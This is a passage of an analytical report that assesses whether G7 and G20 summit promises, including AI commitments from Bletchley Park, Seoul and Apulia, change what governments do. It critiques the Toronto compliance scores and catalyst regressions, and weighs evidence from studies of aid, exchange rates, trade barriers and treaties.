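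The bigger problem is which promises the researchers scored. By Kirton's count, the leaders made 32 commitments on AI from 2018 to 2023, and the researchers scored four. Most of those they scored, in those years and later, are promises to talk, explore, rally or keep spending, and the latest two reflect the G7's shift from AI's risks towards its adoption. None commits a government to testing an AI model or restricting a company. At Apulia, in Italy, the leaders promised to build on the outcomes of the AI summit in Seoul and to deepen coordination between their AI institutes. Both promises bear directly on whether the AI summits change anything, but neither was among the 20 that researchers scored that year.

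### What earned full marks

At Apulia, the G7 leaders promised to try to make AI promote "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" in employment. Under the scoring rule in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), a member earned +1 for at least four "strong" actions, such as funding research on how AI will change work or setting up retraining programmes. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending a meeting, earned 0. Seven members got +1 and France got 0.

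Canada's long list includes a CAD 200 million programme to help regional businesses adopt AI, a fund of up to CAD 300 million for computing power, a strategy for using AI in the civil service and the launch of an AI safety institute. It also includes support for a telecommunications project by Ericsson and a CAD 7 million package for six firms whose products included drones that monitor avalanches. Many of these measures may be good policy, but they are only loosely connected to equal opportunities at work. Some of the money also predates the promise. The safety institute came out of the federal budget presented in April 2024, two months before the summit.

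Germany's list includes the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Kirton says the law was created in December 2023, six months before the Apulia summit, and the EU was very unlikely to abandon it in the seven weeks after the summit. Other entries are newer, such as a centre in Osnabrück that helps medium-sized companies use AI and has €8.3 million of federal and state money.

The analysts connect none of the domestic measures they list for Canada, France and Germany to the Apulia promise. Italy's list includes a pilot scheme for monitoring a code of conduct for AI developers and an AI hub for developing countries. Both came out of the G7, which Italy chaired that year, but they carry out other G7 plans and have little to do with equal opportunities at work. The lists for all four countries also include a July 2024 statement in which G7 science ministers reaffirmed their commitment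 to training in AI, so the analysts counted a further promise as evidence of compliance.

France's mark of 0 is odd because France was hosting the Paris AI summit, and the rule gave leading international summits on AI and work as an example of strong action. The analyst acknowledged the summit but concluded that France had taken only a few strong actions and had not allocated significant money. Germany's list of credited actions, however, included endorsing the summit's statement.

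The G20's 2023 promise was easier to keep. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) gave +1 to all 20 members, including China and Russia. A member had to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions about governing it. Spoken support counted as cooperation, and a member did not have to start anything new.

Australia got credit for attending the summit at Bletchley Park and signing its declaration, and later for signing the Seoul texts. Brazil's list also includes the Bletchley Declaration. Under this scoring, a state keeps a promise made at one summit by signing a text at another. The score is a reasonable measure of compliance, because leaders had promised to discuss AI and did. But it can't help show that summits change what states do as well as what they say.

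Argentina's and Australia's lists also include two resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. Every UN member shares in a consensus, whatever it promised at the G20. Switzerland is not in the G20 and made no such promise, but it joined the same consensus and had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. By the same rule, it would very probably have earned +1 too. If so, this score did not detect any effect of the G20 promise.

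The nearest thing to a traceable action comes from the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, where leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" of advancing their work on AI, sharing research and bringing international initiatives together. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) divided this promise into four parts and required members to act on three of them, and all eight members got full marks.

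Canada's first listed action is the founding of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for research and policy advice. The Canadian and French leaders launched it at Biarritz on 26 August 2019, a day before the assessed period began. Eleven days later, Canadian ministers announced a centre in Montreal to support the partnership, with CAD 10 million from the federal government and CAD 5 million from Quebec. Two governments seldom agree on a budget that quickly, so they had probably planned the centre earlier. The summit may still have set the timetable or persuaded other countries to join. But that would be an effect of the meeting and the announcement rather than of the promise to keep exploring, which the analysts scored.

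### What the scorers concede, and how they reply

The Toronto groups do not claim to measure the summit effect. In their manual, they ask for a "conscious new or altered effort" after the summit, but also accept that a government may fulfil a promise by chance, since "strict causality between the summit commitment and compliant action is not required". Analysts may give an action more weight if they find evidence that the promise caused it. The groups point out that the same commitment often appears in other international texts or in a government's own plans, and that nobody can assume the summit was the full cause without tracing each decision in detail. This rules out Kirton's inference from 92% if Kirton means that governments acted because leaders promised.

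The rules give full marks to a member that has already done everything a promise requires and does not reverse it. The manual calls this "inherited" compliance. If leaders promise to ratify a treaty, for example, a country that ratified it long ago gets +1. The groups argue that staying in the treaty is also a decision, since the country could have left. They make a similar argument for promises that leaders repeat every year, which they assume would otherwise expire or dwindle. That seems plausible for aid budgets, where finance ministries look for savings, but less plausible for AI investment in 2025, which few governments wanted to cut.

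Speeches also count towards compliance, though not for much. The manual ranks compliant actions by depth. The lowest is verbal reaffirmation, where an official, minister or leader mentions the subject or the promise again. The higher ones are, in order, assigning an official to follow up, attending meetings, allocating money and staff, running programmes, changing the law and enforcing it. How much a speech counts depends on the rule for each commitment. Under the Apulia rule, speeches alone could earn no more than 0. For the G20 promise, spoken support could contribute to full marks because the promise was mostly about talking.

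Selecting 20 promises out of 148 could bias the results. The researchers put importance and balance across subjects first, but they may then favour promises that members can fulfil within a year, that have reliable public information or that are easy to write scoring rules for. The research groups reply that they choose systematically and aim for a representative set. They may achieve that for the summit as a whole, but they usually score only one or two AI promises a year, so the AI result depends largely on which promises they choose.

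Volunteers do the scoring. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen present this as a sign of independence, because the G7 assessments receive no direct funding. The groups publish the sources for each mark, ask readers for corrections and will change a score if new evidence turns up. But different analysts usually grade different countries, and the groups admit that the marks inevitably involve judgement. There are also mistakes in the published results, such as the Kananaskis promise on border management, which scores 94% in the written summary but 100% in the table.

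Missing evidence lowers scores, as the groups acknowledge, and it may lower some governments' scores more than others. The Apulia analysts relied on Google Translate for many French and German documents. It is easier to credit a government that publishes everything in English, which may have helped Canada and the United Kingdom, although it did little for the United States. A year is also too short to keep some promises, and a government may be right to drop one if circumstances change.

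Some leaders pay attention to the scores. After the 2015 summit, Chancellor Angela Merkel cited the University of Toronto's scores of about 80% for the G7 and 87% for Germany, and said leaders would check again the following year. But leaders can raise their scores by making easier promises as well as by keeping hard ones.

Kirton tried to allow for this in a section added to the manual in March 2026. It classes a promise as ambitious if its verb means doing more than before, such as "adopt" or "implement", and as unambitious if it doesn't, such as "sustain" or "develop a roadmap". Twelve of the 20 Kananaskis promises were ambitious and averaged 78% in the interim assessment, while the other eight averaged 35%. Kirton calls this perhaps paradoxical, since the ambitious promises should have been harder to keep.

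Most of the paradox comes from an error. Kirton had halved the scores of the unambitious promises as a penalty, so their actual average was about 70%, not 35%. The interim score the groups published confirms this. It was 75%, which is the average of 12 promises at 78% and eight at 70%. With eight at 35%, it would have been 61%. A gap of eight points remains, but a promise's verb is a poor guide to how much a government has to change to keep it. A government that was about to cut a programme has to change a lot to "sustain" it, while one that has already bought software can "adopt" it with very little effort.

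## What goes with higher compliance: statistical studies of G7 and G20 promises

The Toronto groups also use their scores to look for features that distinguish the promises governments keep from those they don't. They call a feature a "compliance catalyst" if it seems to raise compliance. The catalysts in the Global Governance Program's manual include deadlines, sums of money, references to a named organisation and a prominent place in the text. By February 2011 the researchers had identified more than 20 catalysts. If catalysts work, a host can raise compliance easily, by redrafting a few sentences or calling a meeting of ministers.

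### The main regression

The largest published test with full results is by Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*. They took 5,407 marks on 277 promises from the G20 summits of 2008 to 2018 and ran a regression, which estimates how compliance differs when one feature changes and the others stay the same:

compliance = constant + b₁ × feature 1 + b₂ × feature 2 + … + effects of GDP and year + error

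Each b is the difference, in percentage points, that goes with one feature.

| Feature of the promise | Difference in compliance |
|---|---|
| Strongly binding verb ("pledge") instead of a weak one ("support") | +12.3 |
| Ministers met on the same subject | +4.4 |
| Ten more promises on the same subject | +2.6 |
| Mentions developing countries | −9.5 |
| Contains a specific date | −15.1 |

More promises at a summit went with lower compliance up to a total of 236 promises, and with higher compliance beyond that. At first, ten more promises went with a drop of 0.95 points. The decline then slowed, and at its lowest point compliance was down about 11 points. The rising part of the curve rests on little data. Only three of the 13 summits in the period made more than 236 promises, according to *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026), and one of those, Hamburg in 2017,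 made 531. Kirton and Rapson suggest that unusually good cooperation among leaders might produce both many promises and high compliance.

There is less evidence here than 5,407 marks would suggest. Every member responds to the same wording, so what the data can reveal about dates or verbs comes from 277 promises. Members' marks on a promise also tend to move together. In the G7, Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, found that when one member complied, the others were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to comply. If the correlation in the G20 is about 0.35, the usual correction for about 19.5 members per promise is

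1 + (19.5 − 1) × 0.35 ≈ 7.5

The marks then contain about as much information on wording as 720 independent ones, and the margins of error should be about 2.7 times wider. Kirton and Rapson don't mention correcting for this. The results for dates and verbs may well hold after the correction, but the 4.4 points for ministerial meetings could easily be due to chance.

### What a host can do with 7%

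Kirton and Rapson point out that their variables explain only about 7% of the variation in compliance. The typical error of a prediction shrinks with the square root of what remains unexplained:

√(1 − 0.07) ≈ 0.96

Predicting a member's mark from the promise's wording, the ministerial calendar, the year and the member's wealth therefore gives about 4% less error than always guessing the average.

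They infer that compliance depends mostly on things outside the G20's control, which seems right. They also suggest that leaders' actions may be largely independent of their commitments. That doesn't follow, because the data cover only promised actions and include no unpromised ones for comparison.

Drafting can still matter when the percentage is low. If strong verbs really added 12 points on average, a host should use them, even though individual results would still vary enormously. But governments probably accept "pledge" more readily when they already plan to act. If so, a host who talks reluctant governments into a stronger verb would gain very little. Kirton and Rapson warn against treating their results as definitely causal, but in their recommendations they describe the effects of verbs and ministerial meetings as confirmed.

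### Forecasting which promises will fail

Statistical patterns can help predict compliance even when its cause is unknown. Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for global governance*, used 5,994 G7 marks and 7,940 G20 marks to build two free online tools. A user enters the features of a promise, and the tool estimates how likely each member is to comply. The tools are meant to let leaders direct help to governments that look likely to fail. Indonesia, for example, looked unlikely to keep a 2023 promise on reducing disaster risk, so other members could have offered money or expertise.

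The regressions behind this work again explain little, 7.3% of the variation for the G7 and 8.3% for the G20. Rapson and Kirton report changes in the "probability" of compliance, such as 110% more for G20 promises on macroeconomic policy. Since members fully met 54% of G20 promises on average, an increase of 110% would take the probability above 100%, so these must be changes in the odds. A specific date cuts the odds by 40%, for example:

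0.54 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 1.17

1.17 × 0.6 ≈ 0.70

0.70 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 41%

Including a date in a promise is therefore associated with a drop in compliance from 54% to about 41%, close to the 15-point drop in the earlier study. The two studies probably share most of their data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Rapson and Kirton tested a regression on marks they had set aside, and it predicted 67% of them correctly. Always guessing that members will comply would be right about 62% of the time for the G7 and 54% for the G20. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees, was right 88% of the time for the G7 and 86% for the G20. But if Rapson and Kirton set the marks aside at random, the forest was trained on other members' marks for the same promises, and its accuracy would partly reflect memorization.

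A fairer test would be a summit whose data wasn't used to build the model. Rapson and Kirton published forecasts for the G20's 2023 New Delhi summit, giving eight trade promises only a 30–40% chance of compliance. The groups have since scored a selection of that summit's promises, so anyone could check the forecasts for those promises.

### Why promises with deadlines score worse

The result for deadlines is awkward, because they are supposed to help outsiders hold governments to their promises. Kirton and Rapson think a deadline makes compliance harder, but add that leaders may want one anyway. The result has at least three explanations, with very different implications for a summit host.

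A date might discourage action, for instance because officials leave the work until it is nearly due. If they do, records of when governments passed laws and spent money should show that governments started later on dated promises than on similar undated ones.

Negotiators may also attach dates mostly to hard promises, such as raising money or cutting emissions. To check this, people who don't know the scores could rate each promise on how much it costs and whether it needs a new law. Researchers could then compare dated and undated promises of equal difficulty. Rapson and Kirton found that G20 promises that mention money do even worse than those with dates, which gives this explanation some indirect support.

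Or a date may just make failure easier to see. An analyst can count many kinds of activity towards an undated promise, but a missed deadline is hard to excuse. The manual is stricter still about long deadlines, which it splits into yearly targets. If leaders promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, members must raise their share of $20 billion in the first year. A government that plans to pay most of its share in 2024 would lose marks even if it eventually paid in full. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the dates from old promises and asking new analysts to score them. If the gap between dated and undated promises closed, the dates had affected the scoring rather than what governments did.

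Smaller studies suggest that the length of a deadline matters. Kirton and Cormier review a study of 30 health promises in which one-year timetables went with higher compliance, and another of 35 in which timetables longer than a year went with lower compliance. Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, associate deadlines of six months or less with better compliance on G20 climate promises. But for G7 climate promises, Warren (2021), in *Improving G7 Performance on Climate Change*, reports nearly the same compliance with a one-year timetable (74%) as with a longer one (72%). Length is probably not the whole explanation, since Rapson and Kirton list long timeframes and specific dates separately and find lower compliance with each.

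Nobody seems to have run the tests that would settle why promises with deadlines get lower compliance scores. It seems more likely that these promises are harder to keep or are scored more strictly, because it is hard to see why a deadline alone would make a ministry do so much less. If so, a host who removed the dates would get a higher score without getting more action.

### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

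Strong verbs are the feature most consistently associated with higher compliance. In the G20, compliance averaged 77% for strongly worded climate promises and 67% for weakly worded ones, although Kirton and colleagues had only seven strong promises and 14 weak ones. They write in their introduction that weak wording went with higher compliance, but their figures show the opposite. In the G7, the averages were 75% for strong wording and 72% for weak.

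The size of the gap depends on how researchers classify the verbs. The manual lists 29 G20 climate promises with their scores, and those with strong verbs average 81%, against 61% for those with weak verbs. But the coders counted "will support" as strong and "support" as weak. Moving the three "will support" promises to the weak group narrows the gap to 13 points.

A few unusual promises can affect the result just as much. Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, found that 12 strongly worded promises from the 1996 summit in Lyon averaged 78% compliance, while nine weakly worded ones averaged 60%. Two of the nine, one about UN resolutions on Iraq and Libya and the other about an energy organisation for the Korean peninsula, scored just 25% each. Without them, the weak promises average 70% and the gap shrinks to eight points, about the same as at Kananaskis in 2025.

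Kirton uses the same classification to ask whether G7 promises have become less ambitious. The share of strongly worded promises fell from 93% at the first summit in 1975 to 51% in 1996, and was 60% among the 20 promises researchers selected in 2025. Compliance rose over the same decades. That would fit Downs and colleagues' theory that governments comply because they choose easy promises, but three summits are weak evidence for a trend. Kirton's coding for 1975 was also generous, since it classed a statement that leaders "believe" trade talks "should be accelerated" as ambitious.

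Results for ministerial meetings conflict. Warren found that G7 compliance on climate averaged 77% in years when environment ministers met and 69% in other years. Kirton and Cormier, who analysed 2,765 compliance marks across all subjects, found no effect from meetings alone. When the G7 also had a formal mechanism for checking on its promises, meetings were associated with about three points more compliance. For sustainable development the estimate was 25 points, but that model as a whole was not statistically significant and explained about 0.2% of the variation.

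In Rapson and Kirton's G20 model, the odds of compliance were 55% higher when there was a meeting before the summit and 49% higher when there was one after it. A meeting before the summit can improve the text, and one afterwards can check on progress, so it would be a coincidence if they helped almost equally. More likely, governments hold meetings on subjects they already care about, and they also act on those subjects.

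Studies disagree on whether leaders should make more or fewer promises. On climate, Kirton and colleagues found higher compliance when the G7 made more promises and when the G20 made fewer. In his review of the G20, Kirton favours "the more the merrier", based partly on macroeconomic policy, which had 530 promises and 81% compliance. But development, with the next highest number of promises (415), had only 68% compliance. The subject "international cooperation" is among the best predictors of success in Rapson and Kirton's G7 model and the worst in their G20 model.

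Some of these patterns are surely accidents. Suppose researchers test 20 catalysts that do nothing, and accept any result that would arise by chance 5% of the time. The probability that at least one looks effective is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Average compliance with G7 climate promises rose from 54% in the 1980s to 80% after 2015, so anything that became more common over those years will appear to raise compliance. Warren found that the G7 complied more in years when the G20 did, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the upward trend. Most of Warren's other comparisons are simple averages without that adjustment. One shows 85% compliance on climate after summits that mentioned Indigenous Peoples and 72% after those that didn't, but only four summits mentioned them, and one of those made no climate promises.

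Differences in compliance between members are at least as large as most differences between wordings. Kirton and Rapson put average G20 compliance at 85% for the EU and the United Kingdom and 56% for Saudi Arabia. On G20 climate promises, G7 members averaged 81%, while the original BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) averaged 61%. Kirton and colleagues suggest that democracy may explain these differences, though wealth, administrative capacity and how easily analysts can find evidence would predict much the same ranking.

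### The verbs in the AI summit texts

Strong verbs are the best-supported catalyst, so the classifications below show where the AI summits used them. The classifications follow the manual's lists and its notes on particular verbs. The Bletchley wording comes from the UK government's text and the Seoul wording from the Australian government's.

| Wording | Text | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "are committed to" promoting AI education | Seoul, ministers | Strong |
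| "strive to" promote cooperation on safety research | Seoul, leaders | Strong |
| "support" existing efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes | Seoul, leaders | Weak |
| "resolve to" support a research network on frontier AI safety | Bletchley Park | Not listed |
| "plan to" identify thresholds for severe risk | Seoul, ministers | Not listed |
| "look forward to" meeting again in 2024 | Bletchley Park | Not a commitment |
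| "take note of" a voluntary charter | New Delhi | Not a commitment |

The manual's lists omit two of the most important verbs. One is "resolve", the main verb of action in the Bletchley Declaration. In coding the Lyon summit, Kirton classed "resolved to combat corruption" as strong but "resolved to complete" trade negotiations as weak, which leaves the verb's strength unsettled. A classification that depends this much on the coder can't support fine distinctions between AI summits.

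In their Seoul statement, ministers wrote "are committed to" four times, about access to AI resources, research, education and using AI against problems such as climate change. They never used the phrase in the section on safety, where they mostly "recognize", "acknowledge" and "encourage". This pattern is consistent with governments saving their strongest verbs for things they already want to do, which is a reason to doubt that using "commit" in the safety section would have changed what they did.

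The sentence about meeting again in 2024 has a date, but its verb is too weak for it to count as a promise. Governments still met in Seoul in May 2024. The ministers' plan to identify risk thresholds before the Paris summit also has a deadline and a cautious verb. Kirton and Rapson's results on dates would suggest poor compliance, while the G7 health study's results on one-year timetables would suggest better compliance. A host who wanted a better compliance score could have dropped the deadline, but then nobody at the Paris summit could have said that the work was late.

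## Studies that compare behaviour with and without a summit promise

Because the Toronto scores cover only promised actions, a few researchers have looked for comparisons in aid budgets, exchange rates and records of trade barriers. Their results depend heavily on what each chose to represent behaviour without the promise.

### Foreign aid after G7 declarations

The best evidence that a summit text can change what governments do comes from foreign aid. Cormier and colleagues used the Toronto groups' data to count the promises the G7 made each year in 30 policy areas, from health to nuclear safety, between 1975 and 2021. They did not use the compliance marks. They classed an area as emphasised if leaders made more promises in it than they had the year before. This happened 342 times, while the number fell or stayed the same 954 times.

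They then estimated how much faster aid grew in emphasised areas:

change in aid = b × emphasis + last year's change in aid + earlier trust funds + effects of area and year + error

A trust fund is money that donors set aside for one purpose and give to an organisation such as the World Bank to manage. The area effects control for lasting differences between subject areas, and the year effects control for anything that raised or lowered all aid in a given year.

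With all these controls, b was about $33 million in extra growth in aid from all donors together, including G7 members, other governments and international organisations. The margin of error runs from roughly zero to $67 million. Rich countries' aid passed $100 billion a year well before 2021. Spread evenly over 30 areas, that would be more than $3 billion each, and $33 million is about 1% of that. Donors also set up about 11% more new trust funds in emphasised areas, and this result is less likely to be due to chance.

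Cormier and colleagues still found the effect on aid when they excluded the G7 members' own money, which fits the idea that the G7 influences organisations that never signed its commitments. The effect on other governments' direct aid, though, appeared only after a year. The results also held after the researchers accounted for what other international organisations were publishing on the same subjects.

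The main threat to the study is that leaders and donors may both have been responding to something else. If food prices jump, the G7 may write more about food and donors may give more for food, without either influencing the other. Declarations may also announce money that ministries have already found. To test for this, Cormier and colleagues checked what donors were doing in the years around the G7's emphasis on an issue. The table gives their estimates from the version of the analysis that covers the most years.

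| When donors acted | Change in aid | New trust funds |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the emphasis | +$31 million | −5% |
| One year before | +$24 million | 0% |
| Same year | +$28 million | +13% |
| One year after | −$4 million | +10% |

For aid, only the same-year estimate is statistically significant, so they conclude that the G7's influence is a more likely explanation than a general trend. That conclusion is too generous, because the estimates for the two years before the emphasis are about as large as the same-year estimate and miss significance only because they are less precise. The G7 may well have been picking subjects on which aid was already growing. The trust fund estimates are much more convincing, because they are close to zero or negative before the declaration and rise in the year it is made and the year after.

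Even so, officials could have agreed in March on a fund that leaders announced in July, and yearly data can't show whether the agreement came before the summit. For example, at Venice in 1987, G7 leaders urged the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, to work out by the end of the year how to reschedule poor countries' debts. Later that year, the club offered substantial relief for the first time. But G7 governments were among the main creditors, so they may have nearly settled the matter privately before making the public request.

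Separating the effect of the text from the existing trend in aid requires something that changes what the G7 writes about but does not otherwise affect aid. Cormier and colleagues tried using the identity of the host. G7 members host in a fixed order and the host controls the final wording, so its favourite subjects get more space whatever is happening to aid that year. This test also supported an effect on aid, but they found no equivalent test for trust funds. The test has a weakness, because a host that cares about girls' education, for example, may also raise its own aid for schools that year and lobby its partners in private, and any resulting increase in aid would be an effect of the summit but not of the promise.

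Cormier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unobserved causes. G7 declarations probably have a small effect on which subjects donors fund, and the trust funds are the better evidence for this.

### Currencies that were about to turn anyway

Fratzscher (2009), in *How Successful is the G7 in Managing Exchange Rates?*, examined 76 statements that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors issued since 1975. In 29 of them, the officials indicated which way the dollar, the yen or the euro (before 1999, the German mark) should move. Because a statement could concern several currency pairs, the 29 statements gave 58 cases.

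The most famous example is the Plaza Accord of September 1985, in which ministers called for the other main currencies to rise against the dollar. The dollar then fell, but it may have fallen because it was overvalued, as overvalued currencies tend to do eventually.

To estimate what would have happened without the statements, Fratzscher built a forecasting model. Its four inputs were the difference in interest rates, the recent trend, the currency's distance from its five-year average and its volatility. Fratzscher fitted the model to periods when the G7 gave no guidance, then used it to predict what each currency would do after a statement. A statement succeeded if

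actual change − predicted change

was in the direction that ministers wanted. Suppose they wanted the yen to rise, and it rose by 8% in a year when the model predicted 10%. A newspaper would call that a success, but Fratzscher's measure counts it as a failure.

| Time after the statement | Moved as the G7 wanted | Moved that way relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 67% | 69% |
| One month | 64% | 60% |
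| Three months | 64% | 52% |
| Six months | 72% | 47% |
| Twelve months | 81% | 46% |

If the statements had no effect, the last column should be around 50%, as it is from three months onwards. The G7 seems to have spoken mostly when a currency was already about to change direction. In the formal tests, the effect of the statements themselves lasted about a month, though Fratzscher extends this to three months in his summary.

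The model may understate the effect, because Fratzscher chose the version that best fitted what currencies did after the statements. If the statements moved the currencies, the forecast would already include some of their effect. Fratzscher therefore treats the figures in the last column as a lower bound. Kirchner (2016), in *The G20 and Global Governance*, cites the study as showing that G7 statements did not cause currencies to realign, but the results for the first month do not support so strong a claim.

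The early effect depended on the G7's reputation. When press coverage before a meeting had been favourable, about 80% of statements succeeded over the next few weeks, compared with generally fewer than half when it had been unfavourable. Statements also did better over a month if governments backed them by buying or selling currency, so some of their success was due to that action rather than the words. Exchange rates also reflect what traders do, so a currency could move even if the government ignored its own communiqué.

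### Other null results

In 2000 the economist Mina Baliamoune tested whether the G7 summits from 1975 to 1992 affected a wider range of economic and financial variables. Baliamoune compared the variables with what a statistical model would predict from their past behaviour. According to Kirchner, Baliamoune found no sign that summit announcements had an effect, and found that compliance with the announced goals was low. Countries that did meet the goals did not necessarily do better economically.

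This could mean that nobody believed the promises, or that traders and companies had expected them and adjusted before the leaders met. With only eighteen summits, a moderate effect would also be easy to miss. The same uncertainty applies to a 2014 study by the European Central Bank economists Marco Lo Duca and Livio Stracca, which Kirchner also cites. They found that G20 summits had no strong, consistent and lasting effect on any of the financial markets they examined.

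Kirchner also finds that G20 members rated as economically freer in 2008 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, got higher Toronto scores in 2008–13. But members with higher scores did not become freer between 2008 and 2015. Kirchner concludes that international cooperation is a symptom of good domestic policies, not a cause of them.

The finding that some governments complied better from the start is persuasive, and is another reason not to treat a high score as an effect of the promise. The rest of the argument is weaker. An index of economic freedom is a strange measure of whether G20 promises worked, because G20 leaders promised things like financial regulation, which could easily lower a country's rating. Kirchner also compares members that complied more with those that complied less, but all of them had made the promises.

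### The G20's promise not to raise trade barriers

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment, restrict exports, or encourage exports in ways that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. They kept renewing the promise until 2018. It looks like an ideal test of whether a summit promise changes behaviour, because it had a clear starting date, it required restraint when restraint was politically difficult, and many trading nations had not made it.

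The G20 did fairly well on the Toronto scale. According to the Global Solutions Initiative, compliance averaged 68% across 19 trade promises from 2008 to 2017, and the 2008 promise on export restrictions scored 90%. But the WTO and two other international monitoring bodies recorded 30 new export restrictions by G20 members between October 2010 and April 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011).

Global Trade Alert, an independent database, defines protectionism much more broadly, as any policy change that puts foreign firms at a disadvantage to domestic ones, including subsidies. By the end of August 2013 it had recorded 1,527 such measures by G20 members since the promise, and they had withdrawn only about 11% of them, according to an analysis on the economics site VoxEU (2013). The database had recorded 273 measures from 2009 by August 2010, and 335 from 2012 by August 2013, a rise of 23%, so any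 restraint the promise produced was apparently wearing off.

The VoxEU analysis also compared the G20 with the ten next-largest trading nations, which had not made the promise in the same high-profile way. The G20 did worse on five of six indicators. Simon Evenett's 2020 chapter, *The Pre-Trump Buildup of Trade Discrimination*, compared the G20 with the next twenty. From 2008 to 2016, a larger share of the G20's trade measures hurt foreign firms, and a larger share of its harmful measures were subsidies. The two groups used traditional barriers such as tariffs and quotas about equally.

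It would be easy to conclude that the promise failed or even backfired, but a proper comparison needs four numbers:

effect = (G20 after − G20 before) − (others after − others before)

Global Trade Alert's records begin in November 2008, the month of the promise, so they have no earlier figures for either the G20 or other countries. In an invented example, harmful measures might fall from 80% to 70% of all trade measures in the G20 and stay at 60% elsewhere. The later figures alone would make the G20 look worse, although the promise had lowered its share of harmful measures by ten percentage points. Large economies may always have been more protectionist, if only because they have more industries to protect and more money for subsidies.

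Even older data might not show how G20 members behaved before they made such a promise. According to Quartz's *At the G20 summit the US turned its back on free trade*, the group's finance ministers had already reaffirmed in 2007 that they would resist protectionist pressures. The G20's promise may also have restrained governments outside the group, if they follow the lead of summits they didn't attend, as Cormier and colleagues argue that aid donors do. Comparing the two groups would then understate the promise's effect.

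### Less visible protection

A promise against trade barriers might also have changed the form of protection without reducing the amount. Global figures fit this. Evenett estimates that new tariff increases affected only about 1% of world trade in goods in 2009, while new export incentives affected more than a third. *Mend It, Don't End It*, a 2018 brief from T20 Argentina, a group of think tanks that advises the G20, reports that G20 members had introduced 6,842 trade distortions since the first leaders' summit. Only 34% were traditional import and export restrictions, and more than 3,200 involved state aid.

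The timing fits too. In the first two years, G20 members used traditional barriers more than the next twenty largest trading nations did. From 2011 to 2016, they relied proportionally more on subsidies and less on visible measures such as tariffs.

There are reasons to doubt that the promise caused the shift. Governments outside the G20 had not made the promise, but those that discriminated more also relied less on visible barriers. Evenett's alternative explanation is that tariffs are less useful when companies depend on parts from abroad, so a government that wants to help them will usually prefer a subsidy. The 2013 comparison points the other way, since G20 members chose less visible measures about half the time and the next ten traders did so nearly two-thirds of the time. The comparisons don't directly contradict each other, because they use different countries, years and definitions,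 but the evidence that the promise led governments to use less visible protection is weak.

Whether the subsidies broke the promise is also debatable. Leaders had ruled out export incentives only if they were inconsistent with WTO rules, and subsidies to domestic firms are not obviously new trade barriers. Excluding export-related measures lowers T20 Argentina's estimate of the share of G20 goods exports facing trade distortions in March 2018 from over 80% to 30%. The think tanks wanted leaders to widen the promise, which suggests that they saw gaps in it too.

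The world avoided a repeat of the 1930s, when countries raised tariffs against each other, and defenders of the G20's promise cite this in its favour. WTO obligations can't explain the restraint of most countries. Evenett calculates that 96 of 123 WTO members could have raised tariffs by seven percentage points, as much as the United States did in 1930, without breaking those obligations. They chose not to, and most of them were outside the G20, so the G20's promise was probably not the main reason either.

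Evenett and Fritz (2017), in *Awe Trumps Rules*, raise the possibility that fear of American retaliation curbed G20 protectionism more than the promise had. If so, that would support Downs and colleagues' view that states need to face a threat before they will give up policies that benefit them.

### How binding treaties have done

Treaties are a useful benchmark, because if even they seldom work, one should not expect much from declarations. Over ten years, researchers at the Global Strategy Lab at York University in Canada searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to an article by their leader for Democracy Without Borders. They pooled the results of the 82 stronger studies and published the work in 2022. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties had mostly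 failed to produce their intended results, and that only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded.

Some treaties may have made matters worse. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to more child labour. Such results call for caution, since governments may join a treaty because a problem is already growing.

The success of trade treaties does not necessarily contradict Evenett's findings, because a treaty can increase trade while its members go on subsidising their own firms. The WTO also lets a country retaliate against a member that breaks the rules, whereas a G20 declaration does not.

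The synthesis found that enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that negotiators could change and that seemed likely to make treaties more effective in fields such as the environment and human rights. This counts against summit declarations, which have no enforcement in the usual sense. But the synthesis also found that treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than through slower legal processes, and a summit can produce both without a treaty. Enforcement may also include measures that don't require a treaty. The protocol for a related review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, and anyone willing to publish who broke a promise can do the shaming.

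Climate agreements allow a closer look at what kind of enforcement helps. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares members' emissions with a weighted average of emissions in countries that took on no targets:

effect = members' emissions − weighted average of non-members' emissions

Researchers choose the weights so that the two sides track each other before the treaty, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement produced a detectable effect. The Paris result is especially relevant to summits because governments set their own non-binding emissions targets under the agreement. The method can detect a treaty's effect, since it found a sharp drop in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, under the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

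The paper attributes the difference to punishment. Under the Montreal system, members can deny a defector benefits that others keep, whereas under Kyoto and Paris the only real threat is that the whole effort fails, which punishes everyone. This explanation is plausible, but replacing one group of industrial chemicals is also much easier than replacing fossil fuels, so Kigali may have worked partly because it required less.

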